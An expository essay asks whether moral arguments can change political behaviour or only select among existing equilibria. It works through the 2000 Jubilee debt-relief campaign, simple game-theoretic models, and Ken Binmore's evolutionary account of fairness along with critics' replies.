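# Can Moral Arguments Change Political Behaviour, or Do They Only Work Through Existing Cooperative Equilibria?

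## The question and the game theory it needs

Preachers, campaigners and heads of government often use moral arguments to try to change how people act. They say, for example, that paying tax is a duty or that rich countries owe something to poor ones. Philosophers, economists and political scientists disagree about whether such arguments work. Some think a good enough argument can lead citizens, parties and states to act against their own interests. The British economist and game theorist Ken Binmore argues instead that only self-enforcing arrangements can last, so moral talk can at most help people settle on one of them.

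### Debt relief in Congress, 2000

In September 2000 the Irish singer Bono visited Jesse Helms, the conservative senator from North Carolina who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Bono was lobbying for Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel the debts of the world's poorest countries. Helms often described foreign aid as money thrown down "ratholes". Bono talked to him about the Book of Leviticus, which commands a jubilee every fiftieth year and gave the campaign its idea of a time for relieving the debts of the poor. Helms came out in support of debt relief, and that October Congress voted $435 million towards it. Bono said that the senator wept. The political scientist Busby writes in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* that the tears may be apocryphal, though a former Helms aide told him that the meeting left the senator a "bit choked up".

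Even if the appeal made a difference, it did not work on everyone in the same way. Helms was a religious man with a record of voting on moral grounds, and nobody had put the religious case for debt relief to him until the campaign reached him. The same aide estimated that Helms could bring along up to 25 of the Senate's most conservative members, who could back the measure because he had, without hearing the argument from Leviticus themselves. Sonny Callahan, the Alabama congressman whose subcommittee controlled the money, worried that borrowers would go back to their old ways and held up the appropriation. He found that he had "incurred the wrath of the church community worldwide", but he let the money through only once he saw that its supporters had the votes to amend his bill on the floor.

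Debt relief was about as easy a test as a moral appeal is likely to get. Some of the support had little to do with morality. Larry Summers, the Treasury secretary, came to support it because the debtors were never going to repay, so writing the loans off was sound accounting. Busby (2012), in *Is There a Constituency for Global Poverty?*, also points out that the cost was modest and thinly spread over taxpayers, and that no strong domestic lobby opposed the policy, whereas campaigners on climate change or farm subsidies face an entire industry.

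### Three routes from an argument to an act

A moral argument is a statement that gives reasons why an act or policy is right or wrong. Threats, bribes and bare requests are not moral arguments, although campaigners often mix them in. Moral suasion is the attempt to change conduct by moral argument or moral appeal without changing the material rewards. Political behaviour is what people and governments do in politics: voting, donating, petitioning, legislating, and complying with the law or refusing to. What people tell a pollster is opinion rather than behaviour, since a voter can agree that debt relief is a duty without ever acting on it.

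An argument has a preference effect when it changes what a person would do without changing their beliefs about others or the material rewards. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, describe this as a shift in the player's best-response function, the rule that gives the player's choice for each thing the others might do. Helms looks like a case of it, though his deepest commitments may not have changed. Busby thinks that politicians' basic aims are largely stable in the short run, and that a well-chosen appeal ties a policy to something they already care about. But if Helms would now vote for debt relief with the same expectations of his colleagues and the same rewards as before, his preference over that vote has changed.

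An expectation effect is a change in conduct that comes from new beliefs about what others will do or approve of. In 2000, each creditor government's decision on debt relief depended on what it expected the others to do. If the United States alone cancelled what a poor country owed it, that country would have more money to repay France and Japan, and American taxpayers would in effect be subsidising the other lenders. Each government had reason to wait for the rest, and several hesitated while the American contribution was in doubt. The October vote could make contributing more attractive to finance ministers without changing their values.

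An incentive effect comes from new rewards or punishments, including those that other people hand out after hearing the argument. Callahan is the clearest example in the debt case, because churchgoers who had taken the argument to heart were making his life unpleasant. Such punishment need not involve money. *The Enforcement of Moral Boundaries Promotes Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior in Groups* (Simpson, Willer and Harrell, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which the members of some groups could pass moral judgement on each other. Those groups cooperated more than groups that had no sanctions, and about as much as groups whose members could impose costly material penalties.

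These effects break down in different circumstances. Someone whose preferences have changed will act on them even when nobody is watching and nobody else joins in. Someone who acts because of what they expect from others will stop if those people don't do what they expected. An incentive lasts only as long as somebody is willing to supply it, and that willingness usually comes from a preference or an expectation. Churchgoers in Alabama, for example, may have complained to their congressman about African debt because the argument had changed what they wanted, or because their pastors and neighbours were complaining too and expected it of them.

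### Nash equilibrium in two small games

A game is a situation in which each person's result depends on what the others do as well. A strategy is one player's plan of action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Binmore's case against the moralists rests on this idea, because any arrangement that is not an equilibrium gives at least one person a reason to abandon it.

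In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) explains it with two players, Adam and Eve. Each chooses either dove, a cooperative strategy, or hawk, an uncooperative one. Each cell lists Adam's payoff first.

| Prisoners' Dilemma | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam plays hawk** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
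|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays dove** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam plays hawk** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers represent everything a player cares about, which can include other people's welfare as well as money. Economists infer them from the choices people make, and the theory assumes only that players pursue their goals consistently, whatever those goals are. If Eve cares about the poor, her payoffs already include that concern. So when one of these tables shows that a player is not better off cooperating, it has already taken any concern for others into account.

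In the Prisoners' Dilemma, let p be the probability Adam assigns to Eve playing dove. Playing dove gives him 2p on average. Playing hawk gives him 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is 1 more whatever p is. The same is true for Eve, so the only equilibrium is mutual hawk at 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 each from mutual dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) uses the same numbers in an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass. Each does better to flee whatever the other does, but if both flee, the enemy captures them both. Promising to stay doesn't help, because a soldier who believes his comrade's promise has just as much reason to run.

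In a single play of the Prisoners' Dilemma, a moral appeal that works only through the expectation effect cannot change what Adam does. Even if a preacher convinced him that Eve would play dove, he would still play hawk. He would switch only if a new preference, reward or penalty changed the payoffs by more than 1.

The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau's story of two hunters who set out to catch a stag together, though either may leave to chase a hare. Mutual dove is now an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hawk would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual hawk is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to dove would get 0 instead of 2. Adam's better strategy depends on p, the probability he assigns to the other player choosing dove. Dove brings him 4p on average, and hawk brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Dove is therefore a best reply when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. At p = 0.6 he should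 play hawk (2.6 against 2.4), and at p = 0.7 he should play dove (2.8 against 2.7). Equilibrium selection is game theorists' term for how a group comes to play one of several available equilibria.

Here an appeal could change conduct without changing what anyone wants, if it raised each player's confidence that the other will play dove above two thirds. Binmore doubts that talk alone can do this. Suppose both have been playing hawk, and Adam tells Eve that he will play dove from now on. If he means it, he gets 4 instead of 0 when she believes him. If he is lying and plans to play hawk, he gets 3 instead of 2. He would say the same thing either way, so a rational Eve learns nothing from it. Binmore concludes that telling people they ought to trust each other more is a waste of time unless they have a good reason to.

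The argument is right about what follows from rationality alone, but Eve may know more about Adam than that he is rational. She may know, for example, that he would lose his standing in the village if he broke his word. A message can also matter by making one option stand out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such conspicuous outcomes focal points, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed how much they matter in games with many equilibria.

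A small change in preferences could also change behaviour. If both players came to value playing dove at an extra 0.5 for its own sake, each would need only 1/2 confidence, rather than 2/3, that the other would play dove, and a player who was 60 per cent confident would switch. An observer would have trouble telling whether preference or expectation caused the switch, since neither would have been enough alone.

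### Repetition and the folk theorem

Legislators, governments and neighbours mostly deal with the same people again and again, and repetition transforms the Prisoners' Dilemma. Let the discount factor, δ, be the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is low for impatient people and for people who think the relationship may soon end. Suppose that Adam and Eve both follow what game theorists call the grim strategy: play dove until the other plays hawk, then play hawk for ever. If Adam keeps cooperating he gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. If he cheats he gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

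2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. With δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and cheating 7. With δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and cheating about 3.4, so cooperation collapses. The threat of punishment is credible because once both players expect hawk, hawk is each one's best reply, and neither has a reason to call the punishment off alone. Adam and Eve are no kinder than they were in the single game, but they cooperate because each can foresee that cheating would be punished.

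The same reasoning supports many patterns of play besides steady cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the most he can secure when the other player tries to keep his payoff as low as possible. In this game it is 1, since the worst Eve can do to Adam is play hawk, and his best reply is hawk. According to the folk theorem, so named because several game theorists discovered it independently in the early 1950s, sufficiently patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than his minimax payoff on average.

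Many patterns of play meet such a weak condition. Adam and Eve might take turns playing hawk against dove, for an average of 1.5 each. Or Adam might play hawk every fourth round while Eve always plays dove, which gives him 2.25 and her 1.5. Eve could fairly complain about the second pattern, but if the alternative is permanent mutual hawk, which gives her 1, she does better to accept it. Permanent mutual hawk is also an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point about social norms that potentially any norm, good or bad, can become stable once enough people are willing to punish violations.

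Cooperation lasts only if the players can easily see who cheated and do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would play hawk in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. The first condition is harder to meet when ballots are secret, and the second when an official is about to retire.

Binmore bases his account of society on the existence of many equilibria. He defines a social contract as the set of common understandings that lets a society coordinate on one of them. Nobody signs this contract or has to imagine signing it. Most of the punishments that sustain it are far milder than the grim strategy, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away. Antwerp's diamond traders, who pass stones to each other without written contracts, come closer to the grim strategy because they permanently exclude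 anyone they suspect of misconduct.

Binmore argues that modern societies still need to police themselves in this way even though they have courts, because police officers and judges are players too, and in the long run they will do their duty only if it is compatible with their own incentives. In his theory, people use fairness to choose among all these equilibria.

### What "only through existing equilibria" could mean

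The claim that moral arguments work only through existing cooperative equilibria could mean any of three things, and a reader can accept one and reject the other two.

The most deflationary view, the maintenance reading, is that moral arguments only support the equilibrium people already play. Adam and Eve, cooperating under threat of retaliation, may tell each other that cheating is wrong. This reminds them of the rule and makes the punishment feel deserved. If they had been playing hawk all along, the same words would not have changed their behaviour. If this reading is correct, moral appeals should raise compliance only with rules already in force, and historians should find that reformers' arguments gained support only after practice had begun to shift for some other reason.

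On a selection reading, arguments can also move a group from one available equilibrium to another, for example from mutual hawk to mutual dove in the Stag Hunt, or from Adam's lopsided bargain to equal turns. This is much more power than it may sound, because a brutal society and a decent one could both be equilibria for the same people with the same wants. Binmore himself allows that people who share an aspiration can get together and "shift the social contract" if enough of them are close to the levers of power. But on this reading, no argument can hold people to conduct that is not a best reply.

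If moral arguments work by selecting among equilibria, people's behaviour should depend on what they expect others to do. A public appeal should change behaviour more than the same appeal made privately to each person, because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone else knows of it, and so on. The change should come suddenly, once people's confidence that others will cooperate passes some threshold like the 2/3 in the Stag Hunt. It should also last after the appeals stop, since a group at a new equilibrium needs no further persuasion to stay there.

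A transformation reading allows arguments to change which equilibria are available. Suppose Adam and Eve each came to put an extra value of 2 on cooperating with someone who cooperates. In their Prisoners' Dilemma, the payoff from mutual dove would rise from 2 to 4, above the 3 from exploiting the other, and mutual dove would become an equilibrium of a single play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent theories of social norms in similar terms, with norms turning dilemmas into coordination problems. An argument that persuaded people to care more about the future, raising δ from 0.4 to 0.6, would also make lasting cooperation possible for players who could not have sustained it before. This reading drops the word "existing" from the claim. The new conduct must still be an equilibrium, but of a game that the argument helped to make, which a believer in the power of moral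 argument could comfortably accept.

To establish transformation, a researcher would want to see people change what they do while their beliefs about others stay fixed, when nobody will find out and the act leaves them worse off. The change should also last as they gain experience. People are used to meeting the same partners again, and Binmore suggests that they sometimes treat a one-off encounter as if it would be repeated. Initial generosity among strangers may therefore be a habit from ordinary life that they unlearn within an hour.

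Social punishment can be a case of either selection or transformation. If Eve shuns Adam because shunning cheats is one of the equilibrium strategies already open to the group, the set of equilibria is unchanged. If she shuns him because an argument has made her indignant, even though she loses something by it, the argument has changed her payoffs and therefore the outcomes Adam can expect.

Economists infer payoffs from choices, so they can describe any steady conduct as an equilibrium after the fact. If someone gives money away, economists can say that person must have valued giving it. Used this way, the equilibrium claim rules nothing out. It has content only if the theorist fixes the payoffs before people hear the moral argument, based on the material stakes or people's earlier behaviour, and then checks whether the new conduct was a best reply.

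Such a clean comparison is seldom possible in history. Pope Francis called for 2025 to be another jubilee year of debt forgiveness, and campaigners made much the same appeal as in 2000. Stewart (2025), in *Debt relief Francis's calls will go unheard in Washington*, reported from the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that the campaigners struggled to find backing among the powerful. The different reception of a similar argument fits the selection reading if governments no longer expected each other to join in, but it fits equally well if the officeholders of 2025 wanted other things. Too much else had also changed. George (2025), in *Vatican-backed report seeks financial reform to avert decades of lost development*, thought that the campaign's environment "could hardly be more different" from that of 25 years earlier.

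Dal Bó and Dal Bó raise a general version of this worry. Whenever someone credits a historical event to a moral idea, a sceptic can suspect that economic forces or the distribution of power produced both. To address this, they use laboratory experiments, where an experimenter can randomly assign who reads a moral message and control what each player knows about the message the other player has read.

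## Binmore's account: fairness as a way of choosing among equilibria

Binmore's doubts about moral argument come from his theory of what fairness is for. He thinks humans evolved a sense of fairness because they needed a quick way to settle on one equilibrium when many were available. The theory supports the selection reading of what moral argument can do, but critics have attacked nearly every premise in it.

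### Why only equilibria last

Binmore calls all the repeated dealings in a society, taken together, the game of life. Its rules are constraints that nobody can break, such as the laws of physics and the limits of current technology. The laws of the land are written conventions rather than rules in this sense, because people break them all the time. The officials who enforce them are players too. Binmore worries less about officials taking bribes than about a bureaucracy slowly coming to serve the bureaucrats instead of the public, which nobody outside the game is there to prevent.

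Without an outside enforcer, only equilibria last, and harsher laws don't change this. Under Prohibition nearly everyone was guilty, so any one drinker was unlikely to be arrested, however severe the penalty.

The folk theorem then leaves a society with a huge number of equilibria. Some are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* reconstructs Binmore as arguing that competition between groups tends to favour these. But many efficient equilibria remain, and people disagree about them. In Binmore's toy example, a honeymoon couple lose each other in New York and must each decide whether to spend the evening at the boxing or the ballet. Both would rather be together than apart, but Adam prefers boxing and Eve prefers ballet. Meeting at either place is an efficient equilibrium, so they can't use efficiency to decide where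 to go.

A leader could announce which equilibrium to follow. Binmore believes that our foraging ancestors had no leaders, so they needed another way to choose, and he thinks they used fairness. They were fair for much the same reason that the French drive on the right, which is that any solution was better than none.

On this view fairness is a way of balancing power and cannot replace it. What Adam can do to Eve, and how well each could manage without the other, determine which outcomes are equilibria, and people use fairness only to choose among those. Most of the problems Binmore considers are tiny, such as who goes through a door first, how long one person talks before the other gets a turn, or who washes up tonight. People solve these so smoothly that they don't notice they are following moral rules. They notice the rules when they apply them somewhere unsuitable and fail to coordinate.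 Binmore suspects that philosophers have drawn their principles from those failures.

Binmore took the main idea from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume wrote that he learns to "do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness" because he foresees that the other will return it. The other returns it because he can foresee what would follow if he refused. Binmore also drew on the philosopher John Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), taking from it the view that morality has no authority apart from the biological and social history of the species, and the advice to study it through anthropology and game theory. He was impressed by anthropological findings that pure hunter-gatherers from Greenland to the Kalahari shared food, especially meat, and put up with no bosses. They also hoarded food secretly when they thought they could get away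 with it, and Binmore thinks they mostly complied because their fellows would punish them if they didn't.

### Bargaining as if one might be anyone

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides what place they will have in it. He called this standpoint the original position. Someone who might end up at the bottom will consider carefully how people there fare. Rawls defended the device on Kantian grounds, but Binmore thinks it appeals to people because they already do something like it, without noticing, when they share out a popular dish.

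Binmore's account of how people came to use the original position starts with vampire bats. A bat that goes without blood for about sixty hours is likely to die, and one that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, related or not, especially one that has helped it before. The bats are in effect insuring each other. Two early humans who struck a similar deal would not know which of them would come home without food on a given day, so each would have to consider that the unlucky forager's share might be his own. The original position also requires each to imagine being the other person, rather than himself on a bad day. Binmore guesses that people first managed this within the family, where they already had a stake in each other's welfare, and then extended it to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives. Treating them this way was a mistake, since they were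 not relatives, but it sometimes led everyone to a workable equilibrium.

He calls the resulting procedure the game of morals. Players choose an equilibrium of the game of life by asking what they would have agreed behind the veil. Nothing binds them to honour the answer, so it has to be one that each of them wants to go along with.

To bargain in this way, people must be able to compare how well off different people are. They do this with what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another, with that person's tastes. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, repeats Binmore's example: someone might rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf, given that Eve is modest, than Adam eating an apple, given that Adam likes apples and doesn't mind being naked. The economist John Harsanyi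 showed that under mild conditions such preferences reduce to an exchange rate between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. Binmore expresses that rate as the ratio of two positive numbers, wA and wE, which he calls social indices.

Within a family, biology sets the rate at which people weigh another's welfare against their own, and a full cousin's welfare should count for one eighth of one's own. Among strangers, culture sets the rate, which people learn by copying those they admire and hardly ever by reading moral philosophy. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) gives the example of a dinner party where everyone agrees that each guest should take a fair share. An eighteenth-century poor relation who took a generous helping of the best dish would soon have learned that his fair share was smaller than other people's.

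### A bargain between Adam and Eve

Let xA and xE be the payoffs to Adam and Eve from some social contract, and let sA and sE be what they get under the status quo. Binmore's rule for a fair outcome without outside enforcement is that gains over the status quo are proportional to social indices:

(xA − sA)/wA = (xE − sE)/wE.

He calls this the egalitarian solution, though it can be very unequal if the indices are. Psychologists arrived at the same rule through experiments on how people divide a surplus, and Aristotle had already written that what is just is proportional. Binmore argues that with outside enforcement, people would choose the utilitarian solution, which maximizes xA/wA + xE/wE. Someone with a high index gets more under the egalitarian rule and less under the utilitarian one.

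Suppose the feasible contracts are all pairs of non-negative payoffs with xA + 2xE ≤ 12, and the status quo is (0, 0). Each unit that goes to Eve reduces the most Adam can get by two. If their indices are equal, the egalitarian rule requires xA = xE, so 3xA = 12 and each gets 4.

In the same example, the players' choice depends on whether the contract will be enforced. Behind the veil, each player has an even chance of being Adam or Eve, so (12, 0) is worth 6 on average and (4, 4) only 4. Players who knew that an outside agency would enforce the contract would therefore choose (12, 0), which is also the utilitarian solution. It is so lopsided because the limit on feasible contracts is a straight line. Without an enforcer, whoever turns out to be Eve has nothing and would rather go back behind the veil for a second draw, which Binmore allows. With equal indices, even (6, 3) would not be stable,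 because an Eve holding 3 would prefer a second draw worth 4.5 on average. At (4, 4), neither player would gain from a second draw.

The egalitarian result therefore depends on the loser being free to reject the deal. *The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright, 2006) suggests that this may help explain why so many farming societies were so unequal, since many of them kept slaves, who could not refuse. The result also depends on the evolutionary model. *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (Bruner, 2018) studied how rules for dividing things evolve and found that stability favours the utilitarian solution.

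Whether an enforcer counts as outside depends on which group is being considered. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, argues that public opinion enforces the rules in modern foraging bands. A hunter who keeps his meat faces ridicule from the whole band and then ostracism, and sharing in these bands looks roughly utilitarian. He thinks prehistoric bands were looser, because anyone who disliked the rules could move on to empty land, so each pair had to police its own bargains as the bats do. A modern band is therefore an outside enforcer for any pair of its members, but not for the band as a whole. An argument that gets third parties interested in a quarrel could then change which kind of fairness applies, as well as who wins.

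So far the indices have been equal, but Binmore thinks they tend to reflect power. He measures power by the Nash bargaining solution, which predicts what two rational people would agree to if they bargained face to face with whatever strength they had and no thought of fairness. It is the contract with the largest product of gains over the status quo. Here that is (6, 3), whose product is 18, compared with 16 at (4, 4). Binmore expects social evolution to change how people see each other's worth until the fair outcome and the Nash outcome coincide, so that Adam and Eve both regard 6 for him and 3 for her as fair. The ratio wE/wA will then be the slope of the line from the status quo to the Nash point, which is 3/6, so Adam's index will be twice Eve's.

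Suppose a moral argument convinces people that Eve deserves equal standing. The indices become equal and the outcome moves to (4, 4). Both players do better there than at (0, 0), so sufficiently patient players can sustain it as an equilibrium, and Eve's gain does not depend on Adam's kindness. But the balance of power has not changed, so Binmore would expect the indices to drift back towards 2 to 1 and the outcome to return to (6, 3).

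The old indices still give the Nash solution after some changes in circumstances but not others. If Eve acquires a garden that yields her 2 whatever Adam does, the status quo becomes (0, 2) and the Nash solution becomes (4, 4). The old indices also give (4, 4), since Adam's gain of 4 is twice Eve's gain of 2. If instead a new tool makes it easier to benefit Eve, so that the limit becomes xA + xE ≤ 12, the old indices give (8, 4) while the Nash solution is (6, 6).

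| Situation | Indices, Adam to Eve | Fair outcome | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 to 1 | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| An argument wins Eve equal standing | 1 to 1 | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
| Eve can secure 2 on her own | 2 to 1 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| The limit becomes xA + xE ≤ 12 | 2 to 1 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) |

### What this leaves for moral argument

In the short run, an argument can show people that their existing standards favour a different outcome from the one they have drifted into, or it can change the standards. Either way, Adam and Eve still want what they wanted before, but they come to expect a different division, and each goes along with it because they expect the other to. In the terms used earlier, this is an expectation effect.

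Binmore thinks changing the standards is much harder than moralists suppose. People will not consent to a reform on grounds of fairness if the resulting burdens and benefits look unfair by their existing habits, "whatever may be preached from the pulpit". A reformer does better to start from those habits, much as Bono did with Helms.

Whether a moral argument has a lasting effect depends on whether it favours the same outcome as the balance of power. Under the original limit, the case for Eve's equality goes against that balance, and its effect wears off. After the new tool arrives, the same case favours (6, 6), where the indices were heading anyway, and nothing pulls the outcome back. The argument has then brought the change forward, perhaps by generations, but neither Binmore's lecture nor his 2006 paper gives a speed for the drift. A historian who saw only the speeches and the result could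 easily credit the argument with the whole change. Campaigners can also work on the underlying circumstances, for example by getting Eve her garden, but on this theory the garden makes the gain last, rather than the argument.

Evidence from everyday life might count against the drift. Debove, Baumard and André's *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* starts from the observation that human fairness is strikingly insensitive to power. Strong people could often force a better deal out of weak ones, yet fairness requires them to share. If that is right, Eve's 4 is more secure than Binmore allows. He could answer that the powerless often get no consideration at all. He mentions nineteenth-century reports of nomadic tribes in North America that abandoned the old and infirm in hard times, and he would expect standards to develop that deem such people unworthy of a share.

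Binmore does not defend the status quo, but he wants reformers to work out which social contracts are feasible, given the power they actually have, before they ask which is best. He accuses radicals on the left of skipping the feasibility question, and conservatives of assuming that the equilibrium they know is the only one. He wants people to use the original position to judge large reforms, provided that they use it as they do at the dinner table, with the indices their culture actually has. When critics ask by what authority he calls one society better than another, he replies that nobody has any such authority, himself included, and that his aspirations are his own even though they are accidents of his upbringing.

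### Do people really use the original position?

The economist Robert Sugden, who commented on Binmore's lecture, agrees that morality evolved and that philosophers have no special access to it, but he doubts that it involves anything as elaborate as the original position. He takes up one of Binmore's examples, drivers giving way to each other in heavy traffic, and considers two cars approaching a crossroads from opposite directions, with one driver wanting to turn across the other's path. In his experience the first to arrive goes first, and when there are queues the two roads take turns. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to, and he thinks a driver who pushes in is behaving unfairly because the rule is general and breaking it harms him. He does not imagine being the other driver or compare their utilities. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and people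 could apply it to new settings by analogy.

Sugden concludes that there are two Binmores, a follower of Hume who studies the norms people have and a mathematician who keeps finding ideal rationality in them. Binmore replied that his position is consistent because a Nash equilibrium can be read in two ways. It is what rational players would choose, and it is also where a process of copying successful behaviour settles. A theorist can therefore use rational choice to predict the result of copying without assuming that anyone calculates. Binmore accepted that social norms usually develop gradually, as Sugden describes, and that his own method is speculative. He still thinks fairness norms are special, because Rawls and Harsanyi arrived at the original position independently and so probably found something real.

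This does not deal with the crossroads, because two philosophically minded scholars could both find an idea attractive without drivers using it. Binmore offers a better test. If his theory is right, fairness norms in all well-established societies should respond in the same way to changes in need, ability, effort and social status. People call "first come, first served" fair, but it takes no account of need, so it doesn't fit. The theory may apply to sharing food but not to traffic.

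Either way, fairness selects among equilibria, and moral argument still has to work within them. But the two accounts differ on which arguments are likely to work. If Binmore is right, it should help to ask people to imagine themselves in someone else's position. If Sugden is right, a reformer should look for a rule people already follow and persuade them that the new case is like those the rule already covers.

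### Why have a sense of justice at all?

Seabright, also an economist, accepts that norms of justice evolved and that they help people coordinate, but he thinks Binmore makes them pointless by assuming that people care only about themselves and their kin. For selfish people to cooperate, they must watch each other closely enough to catch and punish nearly all cheating. But people who see that much of each other can also bargain, and Seabright asks why they wouldn't. Someone who bargained in his own interests should do better than a neighbour who kept imagining himself behind a veil of ignorance. If people were too scattered to bargain, they couldn't have caught cheats either, and the equilibria that fairness is supposed to choose among would not have existed.

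Binmore's partial answer, as Ślepowroński explains it, is that people don't have time to bargain over everything, so they use fairness as a shortcut to a deal they could have reached by talking. That seems right for small matters, such as who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes, where haggling would take more effort than the outcome is worth. A shortcut is also useful when circumstances change, because people can use the old indices to find a new division at once. It is less clear why natural selection would favour a shortcut through the original position, when in the long run it leads to the same division as selfish bargaining.

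Seabright's own solution is to drop the assumption that everyone is selfish. A forager who came across honey in the forest could eat some and hide the rest without anyone knowing. He thinks cooperation survived such temptations because some people are genuine reciprocators, who return kindness and avenge cheating even when they gain nothing by it. Even a few make a difference, because selfish people will share with them in the hope of a return, and will imitate them to gain a reputation for being trustworthy. Reciprocators can also do well if others can recognise them, because "calculators would rather trust reciprocators than trust other calculators like themselves". Seabright suggests that laughter may have evolved as a signal that someone is a reciprocator, since even good actors can hardly fake it.

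Binmore asks what evidence there is for any such inner commitment, and why evolution would not have weeded it out. He points out that nearly all laboratory subjects end up playing hawk after playing the Prisoners' Dilemma for money about ten times. Seabright accepts the finding but says that selfish play takes over less in other games, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

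If Seabright is right, moral argument can do more than point people towards an equilibrium that self-interest will then enforce, which is all Binmore's account allows. Reciprocators enforce norms because they think someone has behaved badly, so an argument about what counts as bad behaviour can change who gets punished and which arrangements survive. That is close to the transformation reading. Seabright's view also weakens Binmore's claim about police and judges. They are players, but Seabright argues that courts and police forces can cope with a few officials who care only about themselves and would collapse if all officials were like that. There is also some evidence that heavier fines for tax evasion can reduce compliance, because honest taxpayers take the fines as a sign that many others are cheating and become less scrupulous themselves.

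### A game that has to end

Binmore gets his long list of equilibria from the folk theorem, which in its original form fails if the game has a fixed last round. In *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow*, Skyrms (2022) points out that human lives and societies are finite.

In practice, a known last round does not stop people from cooperating. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a version of the game a hundred times. The pair cooperated in 60 rounds and played the equilibrium of the single game in only 14. Flood thought this counted against game theory. John Nash, who had developed the equilibrium concept, replied that the players had played one long game, and that a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the end.

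Skyrms describes three ways of rescuing cooperation in a finite game, and they have different consequences for Binmore:

- **Limited reasoning.** Players who can follow only simple strategies may be unable to count down to the last round and cheat there. The game of morals still picks an equilibrium, and Skyrms thinks this version suits Binmore fairly well.
- **Near enough is good enough.** In a hundred rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma described earlier, a player who cooperates until the last round and then cheats averages 2.01 a round instead of 2. Many people would not bother. But people differ in how large a gain they will pass up, and a social contract that asks them to ignore large gains will be unstable.
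- **Doubts about the other player.** If Eve suspects that Adam is an unconditional reciprocator, or that he takes her for one, it can pay her to cooperate until near the end. What people choose in the game of morals is then a set of beliefs about each other. Skyrms remarks that this makes it look like picking an ideology, and that a social planner might in effect be picking a propaganda campaign.

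Skyrms thinks the prospects for rebuilding Binmore's bargaining game on a finite footing are good, and the three approaches can be combined. The version that relies on beliefs would still change the role of moral talk. For Binmore, incentives hold an equilibrium in place once people have chosen it. If beliefs about character hold it in place, sermons, schools and reputations help sustain it, and a society that stopped believing that honest people exist could lose an arrangement nobody wanted to give up.

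### Does the theory undermine fairness?

A person who learns that Adam's larger share reflects what his ancestors could extract by force may stop thinking he deserves it. Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's account is vulnerable to moral scepticism for this sort of reason. If the theory explains why people hold their beliefs about fairness, it becomes unclear why those beliefs are justified. One could answer that morality is a convention, like driving on the left, and needs no further justification. Hédoin thinks this leaves a purely behaviourist view, with nothing special about morality. He prefers versions of conventionalism that emphasise people's reasons for having a convention.

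Binmore would readily accept most of this. He denies that moral beliefs ever had the kind of justification that the sceptic finds missing, and he doesn't expect people to behave worse for knowing it. He compares them to believers who lose their faith, fear that life will fall apart, and then find that it goes on much as before. But this reply is about conduct, and Hédoin's question is about justification. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Binmore's low opinion of argument. If learning where the indices came from leads people to change them, an argument has altered what they count as fair. If it changes nothing, scepticism does no practical harm, but Binmore's hope that science will help reformers has to rest on something other than changing people's sense of fairness.

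Ślepowroński grants the evolutionary story for the sake of argument, but thinks it may count against using fairness more widely in public policy. Binmore often warns against applying the habits of small groups to whole societies, and he attributes odd laboratory results to subjects using fairness outside the setting it evolved for. A national tax system is at least as far from that setting as a laboratory is. Most of the foragers in Binmore's evidence eat what they catch within a few days, and their rules might work badly in an economy that has to save and invest.

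Ślepowroński also complains that Binmore never shows that fairness does better than the alternatives. Markets coordinate millions of strangers through prices, without anyone having to imagine being someone else. Hierarchies act quickly, which is why societies turn to them in disasters. The complaint is a little unfair to Binmore, who does discuss leadership as a rival device that farming societies adopted. He thinks people have been uneasy with leadership ever since, and put up with leaders by crediting them personally with the worth of the whole group. But he doesn't compare how well leaders, markets and fairness perform, and a case for using fairness in national policy needs that comparison.

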